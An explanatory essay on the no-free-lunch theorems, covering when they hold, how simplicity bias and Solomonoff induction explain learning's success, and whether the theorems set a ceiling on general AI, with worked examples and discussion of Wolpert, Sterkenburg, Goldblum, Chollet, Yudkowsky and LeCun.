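Nobody needs a method that works on every possible function, so it matters whether the theorem also holds for smaller sets of problems. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition in 2001, and *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) explains and extends it. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, every non-revisiting method has the same average results if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's values among the candidates always gives a problem that is also in the set.

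Suppose one of three boxes holds a prize. Shuffling the contents can only change which box holds the prize, so the three possible problems form a closed set. Method A opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3, and method B in the order 2, 3, 1.

| Location of the prize | Looks needed by A | Looks needed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The averages are equal, as the theorem requires, but B wins more often. It finds the prize one look sooner in two of the three cases, while A finds it two looks sooner in the third. So the claim that each method wins on "as many" problems as its rival is accurate only if larger wins count for more.

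Igel and Toussaint also give the average number of looks that any method needs on such a set. If n of N candidates are acceptable, the average is (N + 1)/(n + 1), which is 2 for the boxes. With a million candidates, nine of them acceptable, every method would need about 100,000 looks on average.

Now suppose the searcher knows that box 1 is empty. The set of two remaining problems is not closed under permutation, because shuffling could put the prize in box 1. A now needs 2.5 looks on average and B needs 1.5. The set of functions for melting metal isn't closed either, since shuffling the labels 0, 0, 1, 1 can produce 0, 1, 0, 1.

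*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) uses a similar setup, with search methods that differ only in the order in which they check points, to study when benchmark results stop matching the theorem's equal averages.

### How rare closed sets are

In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint counted the sets that meet the condition. With three inputs and two possible values, 0 and 1, there are eight functions, which form 255 non-empty sets. Shuffling the inputs can turn a function into any other with the same number of 1s, but never changes that number. The eight functions therefore fall into four groups, with zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set contains either all of a group or none of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 closed sets, or 15 without the empty one.

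In general, with |X| inputs and |Y| possible values, there are 2^C − 1 non-empty closed sets, where C is the number of ways to choose |X| things from |X| + |Y| − 1. With two values, C is |X| + 1.

| Inputs | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Share that are closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| 3 | 15 | 255 | 6% |
| 4 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 63 | 4.3 billion | 1 in 68 million |
| 8 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 4 in 10⁷⁵ |

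The rarity of closed sets alone doesn't settle whether the theorem applies in practice, because nobody picks sets of problems at random and the few closed sets might be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry and answer it with a separate argument about structure.

In most real searches, some candidates are neighbours, such as two delivery routes that differ by one swap, and neighbours tend to have similar values. Suppose a set contains every landscape in which adjacent points differ in height by at most 100 metres, though the highest and lowest points may differ by 2,000 metres. Shuffling the heights could put the highest point next to the lowest and break the 100-metre limit, so the set isn't closed under shuffling. A set defined by a maximum number of separate valleys isn't closed either, unless the maximum is so high that every shuffled landscape stays within it.

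This argument is much better than the count because it depends on a property that real problems plausibly have. But it doesn't show which method is better or by how much. If a set fails the condition only slightly, the methods may still perform almost equally. Igel and Toussaint say that breaking the condition ensures only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

Their 2004 paper also covers problems with unequal probabilities. The search theorem then holds exactly when any two problems that are shuffled versions of each other are equally likely. In the boxes example, a single prize must be equally likely to be in each box, but the chance of there being one prize can differ from the chance of there being two. If someone chose the probabilities at random, the chance of meeting this condition would be zero.

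### The worst-case theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem makes no assumption about how likely different problems are. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, if the training examples number at most half the possible inputs, every learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some task that another learner performs without error. This error covers all inputs, including those in the training examples.

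The figure of 1/4 follows from the learning theorem. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs and the learner gets 500 examples, so at least 500 inputs remain unseen. Averaged over all target functions, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least 250 errors in 1,000. Its error rate can't be below the average on every function, so it must be at least 1/4 on one of them. A different learner, which ignores the examples and always outputs that function, makes no errors on it.

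An expected error of 1/4 could come from moderate errors every time or from occasional large ones. Let q be the probability that the learner's error is at least 1/8. Its error is at most 1 in those cases and less than 1/8 in the others, so its expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8. For this to reach 1/4, q must be at least 1/7. So on its bad task, the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting at least an eighth of the inputs wrong, which is how the theorem is usually stated.

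Real systems easily satisfy the condition about the number of examples. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and no training set will ever include half of them. So every language model, present or future, would fail badly on some tasks.

However, the theorem gives no reason to expect anyone to encounter those tasks. The bad task is different for each learner, and it may be an arbitrary list of labels that no one would want to predict. The rival that succeeds on it needs no ability to learn, because it only has to contain the answer already.

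The lack of a perfect learner also doesn't mean that learners can't keep getting better. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable procedures for predicting an endless series of 0s and 1s. Under various definitions of success, there is no best learner in this setting, because for every procedure there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others.

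### What the theorems leave out

The three no-free-lunch theorems don't set a limit on scaling, because none of them relates performance to computation, model size or any measure of ability.

The search theorem measures effort by the number of candidates a method examines, however long each one takes, and the learning theorem doesn't measure effort at all. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many programs can turn the same data into the same guesses, some much faster than others. The learning theorem treats all of these programs as one learner. More computation matters only if it changes the guesses, and changing the guesses doesn't affect performance under the uniform average.

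Model size doesn't appear in the formula either. A network with ten weights and a network with a trillion both average 50% on unseen inputs, the same as flipping a coin. So we can't use the formula to predict at what size improvement would begin to slow, or whether it would slow at all.

The theorems also set no limit on how well a learner can do a particular task, whether at the level of the best human experts or anywhere else. For every target function, some learner gets every label right. The only performance level in the learning theorem is 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

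### What Wolpert thinks they mean

In his 2020 account, Wolpert warns against reading the theorems as a claim that all problems are equally likely. He uses the uniform average as a tool for reasoning about other cases. He gives more importance to a formula for how well a method does when some problems are more likely than others. The formula multiplies the method's result on each problem by that problem's probability, then adds up the products.

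In the example with three boxes, suppose the prize is in box 1 with probability 0.6, in box 2 with probability 0.3 and in box 3 with probability 0.1. Method A then needs 1.5 looks on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3), and method B needs 2.3. Wolpert calls a method that does well in this way "aligned" with the problems it meets. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and he thinks they have probably produced methods aligned with the cases they care about.

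The real world is obviously not uniform, as people often reply to the theorems, but Wolpert warns that this alone doesn't favour any particular method. If the probabilities for boxes 1 and 3 are swapped, A needs 2.5 looks on average and B only 1.8. He proved that all methods again perform equally when averaged over every possible way of assigning probabilities, so to justify a method, one has to say how the world is not uniform.

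His main example is cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learners. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each learner on the rest, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that makes the most errors. Suppose the choice is between "always answer 0" and "always answer 1", and all the labels so far have been 0. Cross-validation chooses the first and anti-cross-validation the second. If the next label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two procedures are equally likely to predict it correctly.

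Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation. He says it is hard even to construct cases in which anti-cross-validation wins, and he regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, which tests theories against new observations. He argues that everyone who uses cross-validation relies on some assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. He speculates that a justification for cross-validation might come from comparing methods problem by problem, since methods with the same average performance can differ in how often each wins and by how much.

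The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Wolpert imagines a professor whose search methods have usually beaten a colleague's. Without some assumption about the world, that record gives no reason to expect the professor to keep winning. Likewise, neither a long run of AI progress nor earlier stalls would be evidence about whether progress will continue. Using either one to forecast AI progress requires rejecting the uniform average.

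Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert's 1996 paper claimed too much. Wolpert argued that people have no formal justification for using a learning method unless they show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert himself has to justify weighting all target functions equally, and hasn't. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to whole learning problems. They accept the weaker conclusion that no procedure that works from data alone can succeed on every problem that some other procedure can solve. This conclusion doesn't depend on weighting all target functions equally.

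The two sides disagree less about practice than this suggests. Wolpert wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming all algorithms are equivalent in the real world, and both sides accept that a learner needs some inductive bias. Marc Toussaint, who helped work out when the search theorem holds, teaches the same lesson in *No Free Lunch* (2024), a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin. He calls the theorem "almost trivial" and says the difficult part is deciding what to make of it. He advises noticing what a method assumes, because "you must assume something".

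## Why do learning systems work despite the theorems?

Wolpert and his critics agree that every learner needs an inductive bias, but the theorems don't identify a good one. Neural networks evidently have a bias that suits photographs, speech, board games and mathematical proofs, though nobody designed it for all of these. The usual explanation is that real data has patterns and networks favour patterns, whereas the theorems average uniformly over all possible data, almost all of which has no patterns.

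### Most possible data has no pattern

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare two strings of a million symbols. The first is all ones, so the three words "one million ones" are enough to describe it. The second is a record of a million coin tosses, which would probably need a description about a million bits long because there is no shorter way to convey it than listing the tosses.

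Strings of the first kind are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by at least 20 bits can be at most n − 20 bits long, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ programs that short (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²⁰). Each program produces at most one string, so programs can shorten fewer than one in 2¹⁹ (524,288) of the strings by 20 bits or more.

The labels of a million inputs also form a string of a million 0s and 1s, so the same count applies to the target functions in the learning theorem. Nearly all of these functions are patternless, so a learner that favours patterns loses almost no accuracy on the rest. Suppose it got every unseen label right on every function that a program can shorten by 20 bits. Its average score on the remaining functions would only have to fall to 49.9999% to keep its overall average at the 50% the theorem requires.

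Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a stronger version of this point from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. If we extend the uniform average to infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, then a randomly drawn sequence is, with probability 1, one that no program can produce. Schurz concludes that people who adopt this average start out certain that the world is irregular, so they are not being neutral.

### Real labels have patterns

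In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested whether real datasets look typical of those the theorems average over uniformly. They used a trained network to compress each dataset's labels. If the network gives the correct label probability p, a standard coding scheme can store that label in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. Anyone with the inputs, the network and the encoded labels can recover every label exactly.

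The total number of bits has to include the size of the network, because a network could simply store the answers. Suppose 50,000 photographs fall equally into ten classes. Storing their labels directly takes 3.32 bits each, or about 166,000 bits. With a network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels take only 7,600 bits. If the network compresses to 60,000 bits, the total is 67,600, a saving of more than 98,000 bits. The chance that random labels would allow such a large saving is less than 1 in 2⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

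Those numbers are invented, but the real experiments had the same result. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks compressed the labels of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. They could therefore rule out with extremely high confidence that these labels came from a uniform distribution.

They also proved that random labels defeat every model of limited size. If someone draws n labels at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

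loss(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

- loss(p) is the classifier's average loss on those n labels.
- ln C is the loss of a classifier that gives every class the same probability.
- K(p) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier.
- c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

With two classes, ln C is 0.693. For a classifier that takes a million bits to describe, and leaving out the small terms, the theorem gives these limits:

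| Number of random labels | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 |
| 2 million | 0.35 |
| 10 million | 0.62 |
| 100 million | 0.69 |

These limits apply to fitting the training labels. A million-bit classifier can memorise a million random labels, but if there are 100 million, it can hardly do better than guessing, even on its training examples. A larger model could memorise all 100 million, but it would still predict new labels no better than guessing.

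Real networks often have enough capacity to memorise their training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that an image network could fit randomly labelled pictures. Such a network can represent many rules that fit correctly labelled pictures, so when it learns a useful one, it must somehow favour that rule over the others.

### Networks favour simple functions

Goldblum and colleagues looked for this bias where nobody had deliberately put it. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Then they trained convolutional networks on the pictures. Convolution helps with photographs because neighbouring pixels are related, but in these pictures neighbouring pixels represented unrelated facts. The networks still predicted the labels well.

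To explain this, the researchers used a standard result about rules with short descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the rule in bits and n is the number of training examples, which must come from the same source as the new data. A 1,000-bit rule that fits 50,000 examples will almost certainly do at most 8.4 percentage points worse on new ones (with δ at 1%). For the networks trained on tables, the limit calculated in this way came close to the error the researchers actually measured. The networks had found rules with short descriptions, and that was enough to explain most of their success.

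The same reasoning counts against a common lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems, that a human expert has to pick a suitable learner for each problem. Suppose a program tests 100 million ready-made models on the same 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the chosen model's error on new data will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. (Their printed formula gives 2.4.) This margin is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The program still needs at least one of the models to be good.

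An expert doesn't have to match the model to the amount of data. GoogLeNet, a small image network, did better than a large network on small datasets but worse on a large dataset. A combination of the two networks, with a penalty for relying on the large one, did well on both dataset sizes.

The experiments with language models measured the bias towards simplicity more directly. The researchers built number sequences from short formulas using addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence, counted from 0. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than the much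 smaller ones did.

GPT-3 might have learned its bias toward simple sequences from human writing, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 models with random weights, which had never seen any text. Each model produced a sequence of ten symbols of two kinds. Fair coin tosses would give ten identical symbols only about once in 500 attempts. The untrained models produced simple repetitions far more often than complicated sequences, and trained GPT-2 models favoured simplicity even more strongly. Some of the bias therefore exists before training and comes from how people design networks and choose their initial weights.

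These experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which date from 2019 and 2020, so as tests of language models they are now mainly of historical interest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) reviews later work that helps explain the bias. In 2024 Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Someone who tried settings at random until one fitted the data would therefore tend to find a relatively simple function. This agrees with experiments in which networks found by random search predicted new data well.

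It is less clear how far this explains networks trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting weights step by step. A narrow network is also not quite the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

Goldblum and colleagues also pointed out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't carry out many simple algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation on each input. Writing out their reasoning eases this limit, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite several theoretical results in which models that do this come close to the generality of an ordinary computer.

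### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that applies the preference for short programs to every possible program. It gives each program of k bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ. It then discards the programs that contradict the data so far and predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

Suppose the data is 01010101. One program, "repeat 01 forever", might take 10 bits, and another, "print 01 four times and then only 1s", might take 18. Both fit the data so far. The first has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the second, so if these were the only two programs, the learner would assign a 99.6% probability to the next symbol being 0.

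This procedure limits how much worse the learner can do than any one of the programs. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. The learner's prediction for a whole sequence is a weighted sum of all the programs' predictions, so it is never less than any one program's prediction times that program's weight. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss can exceed a program's by at most log(1/*w*), where *w* is that program's weight. For a 100-bit program, that is 100 bits over the whole sequence, whatever the sequence's length or source.

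The guarantee means that Solomonoff induction risks little by favoring patterns. A predictor that always gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half loses a million bits on any sequence of a million symbols. Suppose a 20-bit program implements this predictor. Solomonoff induction then loses at most 20 bits more than the predictor does on a patternless sequence. If some 100-bit program predicts the sequence perfectly, Solomonoff induction loses at most 100 bits in total, almost a million fewer than the predictor.

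In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter regard Solomonoff induction as evidence that general learning is possible. They say it assumes only that the environment has some structure, without specifying what kind.

### A small free lunch

Lattimore and Hutter applied this idea to the learning theorem. They replaced the uniform average with Solomonoff's weights, which give simple target functions more weight, and proved that some learner then does better than 50% on unseen labels.

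Suppose the learner has seen all but a few labels from a very large set, and all of them are 1. Among the target functions that still fit, "every label is 1" has a short description. The description of any other must specify which inputs are the exceptions, which takes more bits as the set grows. Guessing 1 is therefore better than chance. On all other sets of labels, the learner can score at least 50% by picking one label and always guessing it, so its overall average is slightly better than chance.

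Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it doesn't show how much better than chance a learner can do. They got a more useful result for a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits its training examples. If the inputs are simple to describe and the training examples are a small random share of them, its error on the remaining inputs is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the true function in bits) / (number of training examples)

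With a 500-bit function and 100,000 training examples, this limit is about 1%, or up to about 2% if we include the fixed constants omitted from the simple version. The only assumption about the subject is that its rules are probably simple.

But the choice of examples matters. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings will see only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If a coin toss decides whether the learner sees each string, the learner will probably find the true rule. Real data can be lopsided in the same way as the first eight strings, and a preference for simplicity doesn't fix that.

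### The theorem returns one level up

The world contains patterns, and learners that favour simple ones have succeeded on thousands of problems. This seems to answer the no-free-lunch theorems, since it is reasonable to expect these learners to succeed on the next problem too. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this argument uses experience to justify the bias that makes learning from experience possible.

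They illustrate the problem with functions that turn a whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. What does 0 give? About 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and exactly one in 19 of them gives each possible answer. Most people would say 0, because f(x) = x is the obvious rule. But here is another rule that fits:

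f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

Under this rule, 0 gives 9. The rule looks contrived, and a statistician might reject it because it belongs to the family of all cubic formulas, which can fit almost anything and has 130,321 members, compared with 361 for the straight lines. But the rule also belongs to a smaller family, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², which also has 361 members. Choosing a small family protects a learner from overfitting, or fitting the training examples and then failing on new ones, but the learner can't know from size alone which small family contains the truth.

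Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same count applies to whole problems, even if straight lines have worked on earlier ones. Suppose a learner has met 1,000 problems, and the true function was simple in every one. Across all logically possible series of 1,001 problems that begin with those 1,000, each possible function appears equally often as the last problem, and nearly all possible functions are patternless. If every series has equal weight, those 1,000 simple functions are no evidence about the next one.

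This result applies to evolution too. In the researchers' toy model, each creature computes one function from birth, and survives a day only if, given that day's number, it returns the same number. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will be right on the fourth day, the same rate as chance. Selection can strengthen a bias that the population already has, but it can't create one if all functions start out equally common.

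This is a mathematical version of an old philosophical problem, the problem of induction. In 1748 David Hume asked what justifies our belief that the future will resemble the past. Logic doesn't justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. The past success of such beliefs doesn't justify it either, because relying on that success already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that some philosophers read the no-free-lunch theorems as a more radical form of Hume's scepticism.

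Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that moving up a level doesn't settle the question, because weighting every series of problems equally needs as much justification as the original uniform average did. Their argument is a fair reply to anyone who claims that all biases are equally good, but it doesn't prove that a bias toward simplicity is better than the others.

### Accessible information

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by setting a different standard for justifying a preference for simplicity. They ask whether anyone could have done much better with the information available at the time, rather than trying to prove that the preference will succeed.

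The researchers call the information available to a learner its information vantage point, which includes everything the learner already has or can look up. A predictor is accessible from a vantage point if a short program can produce or fetch it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command. A good language model that anyone can download is accessible in the same way, even though it takes up billions of bytes. A list of next year's stock prices isn't accessible, because no short program available today can produce or fetch it.

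They then let Solomonoff's learner use all the available information, so that a program counts as short if it is short for someone who can look things up. Their main theorem compares this learner with any rival, on any data:

learner's total loss − rival's total loss ≤ I + constant

Here I is the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the learner's vantage point. More exactly, it is the number of bits the rival's code would save someone who already had everything else and wanted to describe the data.

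Suppose the data is the results of 1,000 tennis matches next year, all too close to call. A rival with the results already stored in its code could beat the learner by about 1,000 bits, but nobody can write that program now. Another rival's code might contain ten billion random digits. The older guarantee allowed a rival an advantage as large as the length of its code, so it would have been almost useless here. Under the new theorem, the random digits don't increase the advantage a rival is allowed, because they carry no information about tennis.

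A second theorem limits how well informed a rival can be if a program invents it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a program of r bits, even one that uses random numbers, produces predictors with at most about r bits of such information on average. Useful information about the data has to come from a source such as observation, and the learner's vantage point can also include whatever people have already observed.

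The result resembles an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which Sterkenburg (2026) discusses in connection with Solomonoff. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will work, but hoped to show that it will work if any method does. The theorem likewise doesn't guarantee that the sun will rise. If the world became patternless tomorrow, Solomonoff's learner would predict no better than chance, but nobody without inside knowledge would do much better.

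### Simple in which language?

The oldest objection to all such proposals is that simplicity depends on the language of description. For example, a particular record of a million coin tosses would be extremely simple in a programming language designed to print it with a single command.

Defenders usually reply that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length. So for two languages chosen in advance, the difference in complexity per symbol becomes negligible as the data grows. Sterkenburg objects that for any particular piece of data, the difference can be as large as you like, depending on which two languages you pick. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the objection, and note that any set of starting probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language.

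They answer that people's vantage point includes the languages they have. A language with a command for a particular million tosses would have to contain those tosses, so nobody could have it before the coins landed. This answer handles rigged languages well but is less help in choosing between two ordinary ones. When data is scarce, the fixed constant in the theorem can outweigh everything else, so two ordinary languages may lead to different predictions.

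### No computer can run it

A more serious limitation is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff induction's weighted vote exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next symbol and no general method can identify all of them.

Cleverer programming can't get around this, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Suppose a computer program predicts a sequence by calculating the probability that the next symbol is 1. If the probability is above 50%, we make the next symbol 0. Otherwise we make it 1. Another program can generate the whole sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule at each step. Yet the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 50%. Every predictor that can run on a computer therefore does no better than guessing at random on some sequence with a simple rule behind it.

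People can approximate Solomonoff induction, and the approximation eventually settles on the right value, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computer decides when to stop, the procedure is another computable predictor, and there is some sequence it fails to predict. He concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

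Ebtekar and colleagues offer Solomonoff induction only as an ideal for learners with unlimited computation, and they leave the trade-off between computing time and data for others to analyse. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover any system that anyone can build. A network that only roughly approximates the ideal could perform much worse than a rival that has no inside information but uses its computing time better.

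### Does simplicity do the work?

People often describe Solomonoff induction as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argued that it has "no such justificatory force". In a later paper, he explains that the learner's guarantee of eventually matching every computable predictor depends on giving every program some weight above zero. The guarantee would still hold if some long programs got large weights and many short ones got small weights. In his view, the method's real assumption is that the data comes from a source that a computer could imitate.

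The weights still affect how long the learner takes to catch up with a program. Before catching up, it can incur up to 100 bits more loss than a program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and up to a million bits more than one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Because the weights can't add up to more than 1, only a few programs can have large ones. Any learner with limited data has to favour some programs over others, but Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee gives no reason to favour short ones.

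### Explaining success and proving it

The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues help explain why learning works. Networks predict well because they tend to find functions with short descriptions, and real labels have short descriptions. Further experiments could count against this explanation by showing that networks predict new labels just as well in subjects where nobody can compress the labels, or that untrained networks produce complicated sequences as often as simple ones.

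A proof that learning must work would have to rule out worlds in which the patterns stop, and no experiment can do that. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection to Goldblum and colleagues. They don't dispute the finding that data and networks share a preference for low complexity, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". An answer that relies on past success itself depends on learning from experience. The explanation can still be right, just as physicists can explain why bridges stand without first proving that gravity will still operate next week.

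Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to demand such a proof. Hume's argument and the debate about the theorems both rest on the assumption that justifying a learning method requires first showing that the world in general is suited to learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald side with philosophers who reject this assumption and look for justifications one subject at a time. On their account, many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, where a model is an explicit set of assumptions about the problem. A good method does as well as possible given whatever model the user supplies.

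This gives them a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, which picks the learner with the most errors. Given a suitable model, learning theory guarantees good results for cross-validation but not for its opposite. In the melting-metal example, an engineer can supply the model in which the labels switch only once. She needs evidence about metals to defend her predictions, not a theory about the whole universe. Hume could still ask how she knows that metals will keep behaving as they have, but he could ask the same about anything she believes.

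The local approach suits an engineer with one well-understood problem better than it suits a language model that people use for almost anything, since nobody writes down the assumptions for each new task. Ebtekar and colleagues want their universal learner to fill that gap, but we don't yet know how closely real networks resemble that learner.

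## Do the theorems set a ceiling on general AI?

Critics who use the no-free-lunch theorems against AI usually accept that learning works in practice but deny that it can be general. They argue that if every learner needs a bias, then every learner is a specialist, and a machine with general intelligence can't exist. Some readers go further and conclude that AI must level off.

### Chollet's argument

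François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning software Keras and later designed the first ARC puzzle test, made this argument in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet's reasoning ran roughly as follows:

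1. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so there is no such thing as general intelligence.
2. Intelligence therefore makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. An octopus specialises in being an octopus, and a person in being human.
3. A mind depends on its body, surroundings and upbringing, so nobody can make it arbitrarily more intelligent by improving the brain alone.
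4. An AI that redesigns itself will therefore not set off an explosion of intelligence. Improvement will come from civilisation as a whole, at a roughly steady pace.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't imply a plateau. Chollet expected civilisation to build superhuman AI eventually, and he described progress as roughly linear, which means it would continue without levelling off.

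On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it essentially states that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. He thought citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign", though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

Boaz Barak, also a computer scientist, agreed with more of the essay and didn't discuss the theorem. He disagreed with Chollet about the pace of science, which he thought had been accelerating because people use its results to make further discoveries. He also pointed out that simulating average people in greater numbers and at higher speed would speed up discovery. The theorem places no limit on this kind of progress, because a copy of a researcher that thinks a thousand times faster makes the same guesses from the same data and so has the same inductive bias.

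### Degrees of generality

In response to the theorem, Yudkowsky accepted that no method predicts every sequence well, but argued that some methods are clearly more general than others in the world we live in. Two of his examples are ways of predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 73%. The other is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The table compares their total loss, in bits, with that of a predictor that always says 50%.

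| 1,000 tosses | Always 50% | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, 500 heads | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |
| Biased coin, 730 heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| Biased coin, 70 heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |
| Heads and tails alternate | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |

The 73% predictor does best on the one coin that suits it and badly on all the others. Laplace's rule nearly matches it on that coin and does far better on the coin that rarely lands heads. On a fair coin, Laplace's rule does about five bits worse than the 50% predictor, which is the furthest it can fall behind that predictor in any 1,000 tosses. Yudkowsky comments that the lunch may not be free but is "not all that expensive". A person would do better than Laplace's rule on the last row, because people notice alternation, which the rule can't detect. Yudkowsky ranks people above Laplace's rule in generality, and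 Solomonoff induction above people.

Chollet had also asked whether a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that a learner can start with a strong bias and still overcome it. A learner that uses Laplace's rule but starts as if it had seen 72 heads and 26 tails first gives heads a probability of 73%. If the true rate is 7%, its estimate falls to 13% after 1,000 tosses and below 8% after 10,000. The theorems imply that such a learner needs some experience, but not that it needs an impractical amount.

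Yudkowsky said he was judging only Chollet's arguments, and his own positive case is weaker than his criticism of them. He saw no strong reason why an AI couldn't teach itself to reason well, as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, but few kinds of reasoning are as easy to check as a game of Go.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun has long disliked the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In a Paris talk from his time at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised.

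LeCun put this more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called human generality an illusion and said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't remember enough of the possible continuations. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) gives his wider reason, which is that people seem general because they can handle the problems they can imagine, but there are many they can't imagine. He said there were "lots of mathematical arguments for this".

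One such argument rests on the number of possible rules for sorting black-and-white pictures of 44 pixels into two classes. There are 2⁴⁴ such pictures, or about 17.6 trillion, so writing out one rule in full takes 17.6 trillion bits. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains only 16 trillion bits, so it can represent almost none of these rules, even though the pictures are small. LeCun is right that any finite mind can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. But almost all the rules that the network can't represent have no pattern, and nobody wants a machine to follow them.

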